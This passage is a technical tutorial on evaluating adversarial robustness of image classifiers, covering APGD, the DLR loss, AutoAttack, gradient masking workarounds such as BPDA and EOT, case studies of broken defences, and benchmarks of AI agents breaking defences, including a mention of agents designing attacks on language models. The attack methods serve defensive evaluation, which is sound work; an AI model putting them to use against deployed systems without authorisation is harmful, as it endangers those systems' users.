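Plain PGD takes steps of one fixed size. Large steps keep jumping over the points where the loss is highest, and very small ones use up the iterations before reaching them. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss levelled off after a few iterations at all but the smallest sizes, which gave no better result in the end. The number of iterations is therefore a poor indicator of how strong a PGD attack was. The best step size also differed from model to model, so a tester can't copy one from an earlier paper.

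The other weakness is the cross-entropy loss. If z is the vector of logits, p the probabilities and y the true class, its gradient is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ, summing over the wrong classes i.

When the model is almost certain of the right answer, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so all the terms shrink. A model can reach that state without being any more robust, because multiplying all its logits by 100 pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1 but leaves its answers unchanged. In the classifier above, nearly every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, and dividing the logits by a constant before running PGD gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness. This is a case of gradient masking, which the next section covers.

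### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD (APGD) removes the choice of step size. The tester sets only the number of iterations N, and the attack runs as follows:

1. Set the step size η to 2ε. Under an ℓ∞ limit, one such step can carry a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other.
2. Take an ordinary PGD step to a trial point, z = P(xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓL)), where P is the return to the allowed region. (Under an ℓ2 limit, the gradient divided by its length replaces the sign.)
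3. Add momentum: xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)). The new step has a weight of 0.75 and the previous movement a weight of 0.25.
4. Keep a record of the point with the highest loss so far.
5. At each checkpoint, halve η if either of two conditions holds. One is that fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. The other is that η stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the highest loss has not improved since.
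6. After halving η, go back to the best point on record and continue from there.

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later gap between checkpoints is three percentage points shorter than the last, down to a minimum of 6%. For N = 100, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At the first checkpoint, the step size η stays at 2ε only if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. With ε = 8/255, an attack that halves η at all eight checkpoints reduces its steps from 16 intensity levels to a sixteenth of a level.

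The second condition catches a search that keeps moving without making overall progress. For example, a repeating pattern of three small gains and one large drop would pass the 75% test indefinitely. Returning to the best point makes sense because smaller steps search a smaller neighbourhood, which should be the most promising one found so far.

The step-size schedule scales with N, the number of iterations, so the first 100 iterations of a 1,000-iteration run differ from a 100-iteration run. The longer run explores for 220 iterations before the first check on whether to reduce the step size. Its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

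Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and at three step sizes, on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models, but the average gain was small. Average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the most reliable version of PGD and 54.0% under APGD. Changing the loss in APGD lowered it to 48.5%, so the loss mattered far more than the step rule on these models.

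### The difference-of-logits ratio

The loss behind that lower figure is the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss lies between −1 and 0 when the model classifies the input correctly and is positive when the model misclassifies it. If the logits are 10, 8 and 3 and the first class is the true one, DLR = −(10 − 8)/(10 − 3) = −0.286. Multiplying all the logits by ten gives the same value, −(100 − 80)/(100 − 30) = −0.286.

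The same change to the logits makes the cross-entropy gradient much smaller. With the original logits, p_y is 0.88, so the factor 1 − p_y is 0.12. With the larger ones, it is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. An ℓ∞ attack uses only the signs of the gradient entries, so a tiny gradient still works as long as the computer can represent it. But if the logits are 1,000, 800 and 300, the runner-up's probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷. Single-precision arithmetic rounds a number that small to zero, so the gradient entries become zero and have no signs for the attack to use.

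The denominator also affects which logits the attack raises. Raising the second logit from 8 to 9 improves the loss from −0.286 to −0.143. Raising the third from 3 to 7 instead worsens it to −0.667, although the model is no further from an error. An attack that uses DLR therefore concentrates on one rival class rather than several.

Carlini and Wagner's loss, the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, uses logits instead of probabilities, but it still scales with the logits. Across all the versions of PGD and APGD, it was weaker than DLR on some models, leaving robust accuracy up to 21 points higher, and its advantage on others never exceeded 5 points.

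A targeted version replaces the highest wrong logit with the logit of a chosen class t, and replaces the third-highest logit in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-highest. Without the second change, the numerator and denominator would be equal in an attack aimed at the third-ranked class, so the loss would be −1 everywhere and its gradient would be zero.

### AutoAttack and its 2020 test

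Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack and fixed all their settings:

- APGD on cross-entropy, with one run of 100 iterations.
- APGD on targeted DLR, with 100 iterations for each of the nine wrong classes that have the highest scores on the original image.
- FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, against the same nine classes.
- Square Attack, which uses the model's scores but no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries.

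An image counts as robust only if it withstands all four attacks. The results for five CIFAR-10 defences, at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 or 0.031, show why one attack isn't enough. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Defence | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
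| Level-set control | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.3 | 71.4 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 66.9 | 36.5 | 68.7 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 | 15.5 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

FAB found no adversarial examples against k-winners-take-all, a network whose output jumps abruptly as the input changes, while Square Attack did better than either version of APGD. Against Jacobian regularisation, however, Square Attack was the weakest of the four. APGD on targeted DLR was the most dependable, never more than 12 points behind the best single attack on any model, whereas APGD on cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind.

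Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on over 50 models from 35 papers. For all but one of the 49 models without a random component, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper. The gap exceeded 10 points for 13 of them and 30 points for eight. The original evaluation of the one exception had used a PGD variant with 200 iterations and 180 restarts, and the two figures differed by 0.03 points. Most of these defences came from leading conferences, and some of the papers had tried to follow published guidelines for evaluation. The published figures were too high because each team had chosen and tuned its own attack. But AutoAttack also gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test. On k-winners-take-all, a longer run of Square Attack with ten restarts lowered accuracy from 20.4% to 8.0% (on 500 images).

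RobustBench made this a standard protocol. Each of its leaderboards fixes the dataset, the norm and ε, and tests every entry with the same four attacks at the same settings. If someone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the maintainers can record the lower accuracy. They exclude models whose gradients with respect to the input are zero almost everywhere, models that give random outputs, and models that run an optimisation loop for each prediction. AutoAttack's gradient attacks can fail on all three for reasons unrelated to robustness.

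Models outside these rules still need testing, with an attack adapted to them. For randomized models, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and left out FAB, because its examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can undo them. With these changes, they measured robust accuracy more than 10 points below the published figure in seven of nine results.

### Searching for the smallest perturbation

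AutoAttack answers for one ε at a time. Minimum-norm attacks, like DeepFool, look for the smallest successful perturbation of each image and so cover every ε in one run. The difficulty is that the attack has to get across the boundary and also stay close to the original image. Three of these attacks handle it in different ways:

- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) approximates the boundary as flat and projects onto it, like DeepFool, but biases each step towards the original image. Once it has found an adversarial example, it moves part of the way back and tries again.
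- DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm), an ℓ2 attack, uses the gradient only for the direction of the perturbation and sets its length separately. The length shrinks by a small fraction after each success and grows by the same fraction after each failure. At 5% a step, 14 successes in a row would halve it.
- FMN (Fast Minimum-Norm) extends this idea to the ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. It estimates the distance to the boundary from the gradient while it is still looking for a first success, and makes smaller adjustments as the run goes on.

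Papers on new attacks usually report that they beat earlier ones, but the papers differ in the models, budgets and code they use. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks with one procedure. Its software wraps the model to count every forward and backward pass, stops the attack when the budget runs out, and keeps the best adversarial example found. Many existing implementations instead return the last one, which may be worse.

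Cinà and colleagues score each attack against an imaginary best attack, which takes the smallest perturbation that any of the implementations found for each image. Let A be the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε, up to the point ε₀ where the best attack brings accuracy to zero. The score is

optimality = (clean accuracy × ε₀ − A for this attack) / (clean accuracy × ε₀ − A for the best attack).

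If a model classifies four images correctly and the smallest known perturbations that fool it have sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4, then ε₀ is 4 and the area A for the best attack is the average size, 2.5. An attack that needs sizes 1.5, 2, 4 and 4 has an area of 2.875, so its optimality is (4 − 2.875)/(4 − 2.5), or 0.75. In a test only at ε = 2, this attack would look optimal, because both attacks succeed on two of the four images.

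Different implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results, and Cinà and colleagues found five programming errors in the code they tested. A tester should therefore record the library and version used, as well as the name of the attack.

#### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

Scionis, Melis and colleagues used this score to build ensembles of attacks in *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026). They began with seven minimum-norm attacks, including DDN, FMN and a version of APGD that adjusts its own radius. A greedy procedure then gave queries, a few hundred at a time, to whichever attack gained the most optimality per query. A query is one forward or backward pass. They fitted the ensembles on 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image.

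At AutoAttack's usual limits, the results depend on the norm. Under ℓ2, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models at every budget, and at 12,000 queries they lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points more on average. The largest difference was on an ImageNet model, whose robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. Under ℓ1, the largest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models, with an average gain of 0.6 points. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack remained ahead by 0.2 points on average, and the ensemble matched or beat it on only five models.

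Over the whole curve, the 12,000-query ensembles scored at least as well as AutoAttack on 10 of 13 models under ℓ∞ and on nearly all under the other two norms. The comparison somewhat favours the ensembles, because the best attack in the formula comes from the same pool as the ensembles and AutoAttack's curve had to be assembled from separate runs at about ten values of ε. There is no reason yet to replace AutoAttack for an ℓ∞ test at 8/255, but ℓ2 results, especially on ImageNet, are worth checking with a second attack.

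The stronger argument for whole curves is that rankings change with ε. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the models by AutoAttack at a range of ℓ2 limits, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. Rankings also change with the norm. The CIFAR-10 model that came first under ℓ∞ was in the bottom half under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2.

Comparing whole curves can also save computing time. Every perturbation that an attack finds is at least as large as the true minimum, so extra queries can only lower a model's curve. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000 at every ε, the tester can reject the new defence without running more queries. However, the ensembles contain only gradient-based attacks, which can't expose a defence that works by spoiling gradients, so the test still needs Square Attack or something like it.

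### Controlling the whole ranking

Some systems use a model's ranked list of answers rather than just the top one. A person may choose from the first five suggestions, for example. An ordered top-K attack tries to fill the first K places with chosen labels t₁ to t_K in a chosen order:

minimise ‖δ‖₂, subject to z_t₁ > z_t₂ > … > z_t_K > every other logit.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations...* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) presents RisingAttacK, which perturbs an image so that the model's top K classes appear in an order the attacker chooses. At each iteration, the method approximates the logits as linear functions of the pixels. The conditions on the ranking then become linear inequalities, Aδ ≤ c, where δ is the perturbation and each row of A gives the effect of every pixel value on the gap between two neighbours in the ranking. For K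 = 10, the method tracks 61 logits, so A has only 60 rows but 150,528 columns.

A singular value decomposition of A gives 60 orthogonal directions in image space that can affect the ranking. Any part of δ outside these directions makes the perturbation larger without changing a gap, so the best δ is a weighted sum of the 60. The search therefore has 60 unknowns instead of 150,528. The attack first minimises the distance from the current image, which gets it to the desired ranking quickly, then the distance from the original image, which makes the perturbation smaller. It also clips the largest 0.5% of the pixel changes.

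The published derivation multiplies both sides of the inequalities by a rotation matrix, which does not generally preserve inequalities, so the small problem is not strictly equivalent to the large one. The success rates don't depend on that step, because they were measured from the rankings that the real network produced.

On ResNet-50, an ordinary ImageNet classifier, RisingAttacK with 60 iterations put ten random labels in the chosen order for 99.4% of images. QuadAttacK, an earlier method by the same group, succeeded on 98.7%, but its largest pixel change averaged 14.7/255, compared with 4.3/255 for RisingAttacK. With 30 labels, the success rate was 66.4% for RisingAttacK and 20.8% for QuadAttacK.

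Paniagua and colleagues state that their method, RisingAttacK, is consistently better, but they base this on a score that multiplies the ratio of success rates by the average ratio of perturbation sizes. On ViT-B, a vision transformer, with five labels and 60 iterations, RisingAttacK succeeded on 57.1% of images and QuadAttacK on 99.8%, yet RisingAttacK still got the better combined score. The average sizes cover only successful attacks, so a method that fails on difficult images may seem to need smaller perturbations than it does. With 30 labels on ViT-B, RisingAttacK took 43 seconds per image and QuadAttacK took five seconds.

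All four models were trained in the ordinary way, so these results give no evidence about robust models. RisingAttacK is useful when the ranking itself needs protecting, and AutoAttack remains the better test of the top answer.

### Detectors and segmentation networks

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, and an attacker may want to hide an object, relabel it or invent one. To hide an object, it isn't enough to lower the score of the box that the detector reports. Detectors propose many overlapping boxes and then discard all but the most confident. If three boxes around a pedestrian score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5, pushing the first down to 0.4 only makes the detector report the second. The objective has to include every candidate:

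minimise Σ max(0, sᵢ − τ), summing over all boxes i that overlap the object,

where sᵢ is a box's score and τ the threshold. The sum reaches zero only when no box is left to report. To invent an object, the attacker instead raises the score of a box where there is nothing.

For a segmentation network, the natural loss is the average cross-entropy over all pixels. PGD on that average is inefficient because much of the gradient comes from pixels that the network already labels wrongly. The size of a pixel's contribution depends on 1 − p_y, as in the gradient formula above. A pixel that the network still labels correctly with probability 0.9 has a factor of 0.1, while a wrongly labelled pixel with a probability of 0.01 for the true class has a factor of 0.99, about ten times as large. SegPGD, by Gu and colleagues, weights the two groups separately. It starts with all the weight on correctly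 labelled pixels and moves gradually towards equal weights, so that pixels which are already wrong don't become correct again.

The measure of success needs to be chosen as carefully as the loss. Pixel accuracy is the share of correctly labelled pixels. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is calculated by taking, for each class, the number of pixels that both the network and the true labelling assign to it, dividing by the number that either assigns to it, and averaging over the classes. In an image with 900 pixels of road and 100 of pedestrian, an attack that turns the whole pedestrian into road leaves pixel accuracy at 90% and mIoU at 45%. An attack that turns 100 road pixels into pedestrian also leaves accuracy at 90%, but mIoU at 69%. Reporting only pixel accuracy would hide this difference, even though failing to detect a pedestrian could be fatal. No single loss is best for both measures,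 which is a reason to combine several. Croce, Singh and Hein built such an ensemble for segmentation, on the same principle as AutoAttack.

### Choosing iterations, restarts, losses and compute

For a classifier, a good first run is APGD on the targeted DLR loss, with 100 iterations for each of nine target classes. This takes at most 1,800 passes per image. In the 2020 test, it came within one point of the full AutoAttack result on 21 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. A run on cross-entropy takes another 200 passes and is also useful, particularly if the model has a random component.

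Trying more target classes is usually a better use of extra computing time than adding random restarts. Croce and Hein compared a targeted attack on nine classes with five restarts of the untargeted DLR attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models. The targeted attack gave a lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases, by up to 12.5 percentage points, but used 1.8 times as much computation. On MNIST, restarts often did better.

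AutoAttack targets the classes with the highest scores after the correct one, but this choice can also be improved. If the model were linear, the distance to a class's boundary would be the gap between its score and the correct class's score, divided by the length of that gap's gradient. A class 3 points behind can be closer than one 2 points behind if changing the image closes its gap three times as fast. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes an attack that runs APGD on targets chosen in roughly this way. It reports a higher success rate than the best earlier attack in a fifth of the time.

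The full AutoAttack needs more passes on more robust models, because it stops attacking an image once one of its four attacks succeeds. Scionis and colleagues measured 192 passes per image on a model with no robust accuracy under ℓ∞ and about 6,700 on one with 67.8%. This implies a little under 10,000 passes for each image that withstands all four attacks, about half of them for Square Attack. Attacking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 67 million passes on the more robust model.

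Testing on a sample of 1,000 images cuts this to a tenth, but when robust accuracy is near 50%, the estimate has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. That is precise enough to find a broken defence, but not to tell which of two models is better when they differ by one point, unless the tester attacks both on the same images and compares the results image by image.

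## Telling real robustness from a failed attack

A model can remain highly accurate under attack because it has few adversarial examples within the perturbation limit, or because the attack didn't find the ones it has. Attacks usually miss them because of gradient masking, which makes the model's gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. An attacker who uses another search method can still find them.

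### Three forms of gradient masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three forms of masking that result from a defence's design:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. A defence that rounds every pixel value has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation returns nothing useful. Numerical errors have the same effect, as with the saturated probabilities in the previous section.
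- Random gradients occur when the model makes random choices at each prediction, such as how far to shift the image. A gradient from one set of choices may point the wrong way for the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence feeds its output back into itself many times. Backpropagation multiplies one factor per pass. Fifty factors of 0.5 give about 10⁻¹⁵, and fifty factors of 1.5 give about 600 million.

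Masking can also arise without any of these designs. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking in fully differentiable models that have no gradient-shattering step such as JPEG compression.

### Signs of a failed attack

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if a white-box attack is working properly:

- A black-box attack succeeds more often than the white-box attack. An attacker with the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can do, so the white-box attack has missed something. Square Attack's win over both versions of APGD on k-winners-take-all was a case of this.
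- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one. The iterated attack has probably got stuck.
- Robust accuracy does not reach zero as ε grows without limit. At ε = 128/255 the attacker can already turn every image into the same flat grey, which leaves the model guessing.
- A larger ε does not raise the success rate. Every perturbation that 4/255 permits is also permissible at 8/255.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. A tester might try 100,000 random points within the limit.

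*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which tests image classifiers for ballots, gives an example of the third sign. An iterated attack with momentum left a small network with 16% accuracy at ε = 255/255, where the attacker can replace the whole image. In another test of the same architecture, the single-step attack FGSM reduced accuracy to zero, but none of the iterated attacks did.

Finding none of these five signs is only weak evidence that an attack worked, although finding one is good evidence that it failed. Many researchers nevertheless came to treat the absence of the signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the signs do not cover every case of masking, particularly in models that add random noise. Athalye and colleagues had already said that the list was incomplete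 when they proposed it.

### Replacing a step in the backward pass

Suppose a defence processes the image with a function g before the classifier sees it, and g has no useful gradient. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the real g in the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. If g changes the image only slightly, the simplest approximation is to pretend that it does nothing:

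∇ₓL(g(x), y) ≈ ∇ᵤL(u, y), evaluated at u = g(x).

In a simple example, a one-pixel image has the value x = 0.62, and the defence rounds it to the nearest tenth, giving u = g(x) = 0.6. The classifier is correct when the margin, 0.65 − u, is positive. Here the margin is 0.05, and its true slope with respect to x is zero because a small change in x doesn't alter the rounded value. BPDA instead uses the slope with respect to u, which is −1, so the attacker increases x to reduce the margin. At ε = 8/255, x can rise to 0.651, which rounds to 0.7. The margin is then −0.05, and the classifier is wrong.

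Some steps need a closer approximation. Thermometer encoding turns a pixel value x into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, entry k is 1 if x exceeds k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced the jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp, min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1). They found that the real function has to stay in the forward pass, because using the approximation in both directions made the attack far weaker against this defence and useless against another.

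### Averaging over random choices

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) deals with random gradients. If the model applies a random transformation t to its input, the attacker maximises the average loss over all the transformations the model might choose. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so k random draws give an estimate:

∇ₓ E[L(t(x), y)] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓL(tᵢ(x), y), summing over i = 1 to k.

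Suppose the gradient for one pixel is +5 in 30% of draws and −1 in the other 70%. Its average is 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = +0.8, so the attacker should increase the pixel value. An attack that uses one draw per step gets the direction wrong 70% of the time. If it averages ten draws per step, the result is positive whenever at least two draws give +5, which happens about 85% of the time.

Athalye and colleagues also suggest searching over a different variable when a defence runs a long loop. If the loop turns any input into a realistic image, the attacker can write x = h(z), where h produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged. The attacker can then compute gradients with respect to z without differentiating the loop.

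### Broken defences from 2018 to 2022

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six completely and the seventh partly. Four of the results show how far the original evaluations were off:

| Defence | What masked the gradients | Accuracy its authors reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
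|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | Jumps in the encoding | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, ImageNet | Non-differentiable and random processing | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Random choices | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | A long loop that rebuilds the image | 46% | 9% |

Adding the first defence lowered robustness, since adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy. Its own paper already contained a sign of masking, because adversarial examples from another model had reduced accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% that remained after the white-box attack. The random resizing paper had dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as computationally impossible, but such an attack was then carried out using EOT. The two defences whose claims survived both used adversarial training.

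Carlini, Athalye and others turned these lessons into guidelines in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Under these guidelines, researchers should state a threat model, publish their code and test their own defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed specifically against it with full knowledge of how it works.

That advice is harder to follow than it sounds. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, whose developers had generally tried adaptive attacks themselves. One was an ensemble of networks trained to give diverse answers. It had reportedly kept 30.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.02, compared with 27.8% for an adversarially trained model. The original evaluation used many attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues wanted more varied ones, including attacks based on the model's output scores. They suspected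 that more iterations, or one substantially different attack, would be enough to find what the others had missed. They noted that attacking each image from several random starting points can raise the success rate by ten per cent or more.

Pintor and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), proposed a way to detect failed attacks automatically from their records. One indicator catches an attack that found an adversarial example along the way but returned a later, unsuccessful point. Another catches an attack that stopped while still making progress. Each indicator points to a specific way to fix the attack.

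### A claim from 2024 and its rebuttal

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) claimed about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) at ℓ∞ 8/255, without adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 result was close to those of the best models on RobustBench, and the CIFAR-100 result was about five points above the best there. The CIFAR-10 figure came from only 128 images, so its margin of error is about eight points either way.

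Their network receives four copies of the image at once, at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4, each with random noise, shifts and colour changes. A small classifier at each of several layers scores the classes, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then each class's highest resulting score from all of that class's scores. For each class, it then takes the third-highest result across the layers, so that an attacker can't succeed by strongly fooling just one layer.

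Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the version of AutoAttack for randomized models and judged it very unlikely that CrossMax masked gradients. They also noted that attacks on the model produced recognisable features of the target class. Other researchers had already seen this in robust models, which made it more believable that CrossMax wasn't masking gradients.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code and first looked for gradient masking. A plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes, but became much smoother when they held the defence's random choices constant. They then retrained the model's last layer so that every image had an adversarial example within the allowed perturbation, and checked how often the original attack found one. It succeeded on only 60% of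 images.

Their own attack added one change at a time. The figures are percentage accuracies on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| The same, on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| With EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| With a different loss, more steps and up to 100 draws per step | 11.3 | 13.8 |

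Zhang and colleagues attacked the defence using only known techniques. In the most instructive step, they replaced CrossMax with an average, computed perturbations on this modified copy, and tested them on the real defence. If CrossMax had made the model robust, these perturbations should have failed. They worked better than perturbations computed on the defence itself, so CrossMax had mainly been making adversarial examples harder to find.

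The rebuttal covers only single models trained with the released code. The 72% figure came from an ensemble of three models that were not public. But nothing about that ensemble suggests it would resist the same attack, and the drop from 62% to 11% is much too large to be sampling error, even with only 100 images.

The first version of the rebuttal ran several attacks in a row and mistakenly measured each one's limit from the previous result instead of the original image, which allowed perturbations ten times too large. Fort found the bug. In the corrected version, one program saves the adversarial images and a separate one measures them, so a mistake in the attack can't also corrupt the check.

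### A claim from September 2026

In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (September 2026) claimed 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, with a clean accuracy of 86.81%. Each feature in their network is a vector of length one that starts in a random direction and turns in small steps, influenced by the image and neighbouring features. Before learning the labels, the network trains to predict one altered version of an image from another. They call the combination oscillatory predictive learning.

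The main test was AutoAttack's version for randomized models, which runs APGD on two losses, here with 20 draws per step. The result is an average over five separately trained models. Habibi and colleagues also ran PGD with up to 100 steps, Square Attack, and an attack that computed perturbations on an ordinary ResNet-50 and transferred them. The results against the five signs are mixed:

| Sign | Result |
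|---|---|
| Black-box beats white-box | Present: the transferred attack left 70.59%. Square Attack left 81.81%, the expected order |
| One-step beats iterated | No one-step result; longer PGD runs lowered accuracy from 79.80% to 76.10% |
| Accuracy stays above zero at unlimited ε | Not tested |
| Larger ε does not help | Not tested |
| Random sampling succeeds where gradients fail | Tests with random noise, but no search for the worst point within the limit |

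The transfer result shows that at least 6% of the test images have adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed, and that the model's robust accuracy is at most about 70.6%. That is below the 71.29% of the randomized defence that Habibi and colleagues say they beat by 5.34 points. Transfer was also the stronger attack under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, where it left 78.52% accuracy and PGD left 82.11%. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the figure further.

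Results for the same network without the predictive training raise more doubt. Its accuracy was 64.98% under AutoAttack and 67.05% under the transferred attack, so AutoAttack was the stronger of the two, as is normal. The predictive training therefore appears to add 11.65 points under AutoAttack but only 3.54 under transfer. Much of the gain under AutoAttack may come from gradients that are harder for the attack to follow.

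Robustness is also unusually sensitive to the settings. Switching from two-dimensional to four-dimensional vectors raised clean accuracy to 92.06% but reduced robust accuracy to 0.03%. Two runs listed with identical settings scored 75.85% and 30.13%, with no explanation, though one row may contain a misprint.

Habibi and colleagues did not test an attack built for the oscillators. The 2024 rebuttal suggests a way to build one, by computing perturbations on a similar network that is easy to attack, such as the four-dimensional version, and transferring them. A version with fixed starting positions scored 76.81%, so a tester could also remove the randomness and run the full standard AutoAttack, including its targeted attacks. All of these figures come from Habibi and colleagues' own tests, but they have released the code, and the models are small enough to train on one GPU, so others can check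 the claim. Until an outside team's adaptive attack supports the claim, 76.63% is best read as the accuracy under one set of attacks.

### How well AI agents test defences

Designing adaptive attacks takes skill, and researchers have begun to measure whether AI agents can do it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) includes 51 working implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives the code, 1,000 images and a perturbation limit, and must return adversarial images. It succeeds if accuracy on those images is less than half the clean accuracy.

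General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. A specialised agent did better by working through four steps: run the model, make it differentiable, try FGSM, then extend FGSM to an iterated attack. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed the first step on 31 of the 51 real defences, the second on 22, the third on 13 and the fourth on 11. It failed mostly on the problems described in this section. In one case, it replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient that only added up the pixels. In others, it found a gradient that was useless for the attack and never worked out why. Old software was also an obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

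The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the simplified ones, and that an ensemble of agents broke 37% and 87%. Agents with similar scores on the simplified defences can perform very differently on real ones, which matters when choosing an agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the simplified defences, nearly as many as Opus 4, but only 13% of the real ones.

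These rates are probably too low for current agents. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents designed white-box attacks on language models, and that these attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods. For vision models, *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents a toolkit that screens for masking before it runs computationally intensive attacks, and reports that 92% of its warnings were correct. That figure comes from the toolkit's developer, and the toolkit runs ready-made attacks, so the result provides little evidence of how well an agent could invent one.

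If an agent breaks a defence, anyone can easily confirm it by running the saved images through the defence. But as long as agents still fail to break most of the real defences in the benchmark, a failed attack should count as very little evidence that a defence is robust.

### A checklist for reviewers

1. Write down the claim: dataset, norm, ε, clean accuracy, what the attacker knows, and the number of test images. If any of these is missing, the claim isn't testable.
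2. Read the code for rounding, random choices, long loops and unusual ways of combining scores. Each one needs its own answer in the attack.
3. Compare the results already in the paper. If any attack with less access left a lower accuracy than the white-box attack, take the lower figure and treat the white-box result as unreliable.
4. Raise ε in steps up to 1. Accuracy should fall steadily and reach zero.
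5. Run FGSM and a large random search at the claimed ε. Neither should find adversarial examples that the iterated attack missed.
6. Double the number of steps, then the number of random draws per step. If accuracy falls noticeably, keep going until it stops.
7. Run the version of AutoAttack that suits the model. A high score is a reason to continue, since this is where the evaluation of 2024 went wrong.
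8. Build the adaptive attack. Use BPDA for steps without useful gradients and EOT for random ones. Then remove each component of the defence in turn, attack what is left, and transfer the results to the full model.
9. Test the attack on a model with known adversarial examples. Save the perturbed images and use a separate program to check them against the original images and the limit.
10. Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack. Two attacks that each fool a different half of the images leave 50% accuracy when reported separately and 0% together.

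## Attacking a model through queries alone

The weights of most deployed models are private, so an attacker can only submit images and read the model's outputs. A score-based attack uses the class probabilities, while a decision-based attack uses only the predicted label. The query budget is the maximum number of images the attacker may submit.

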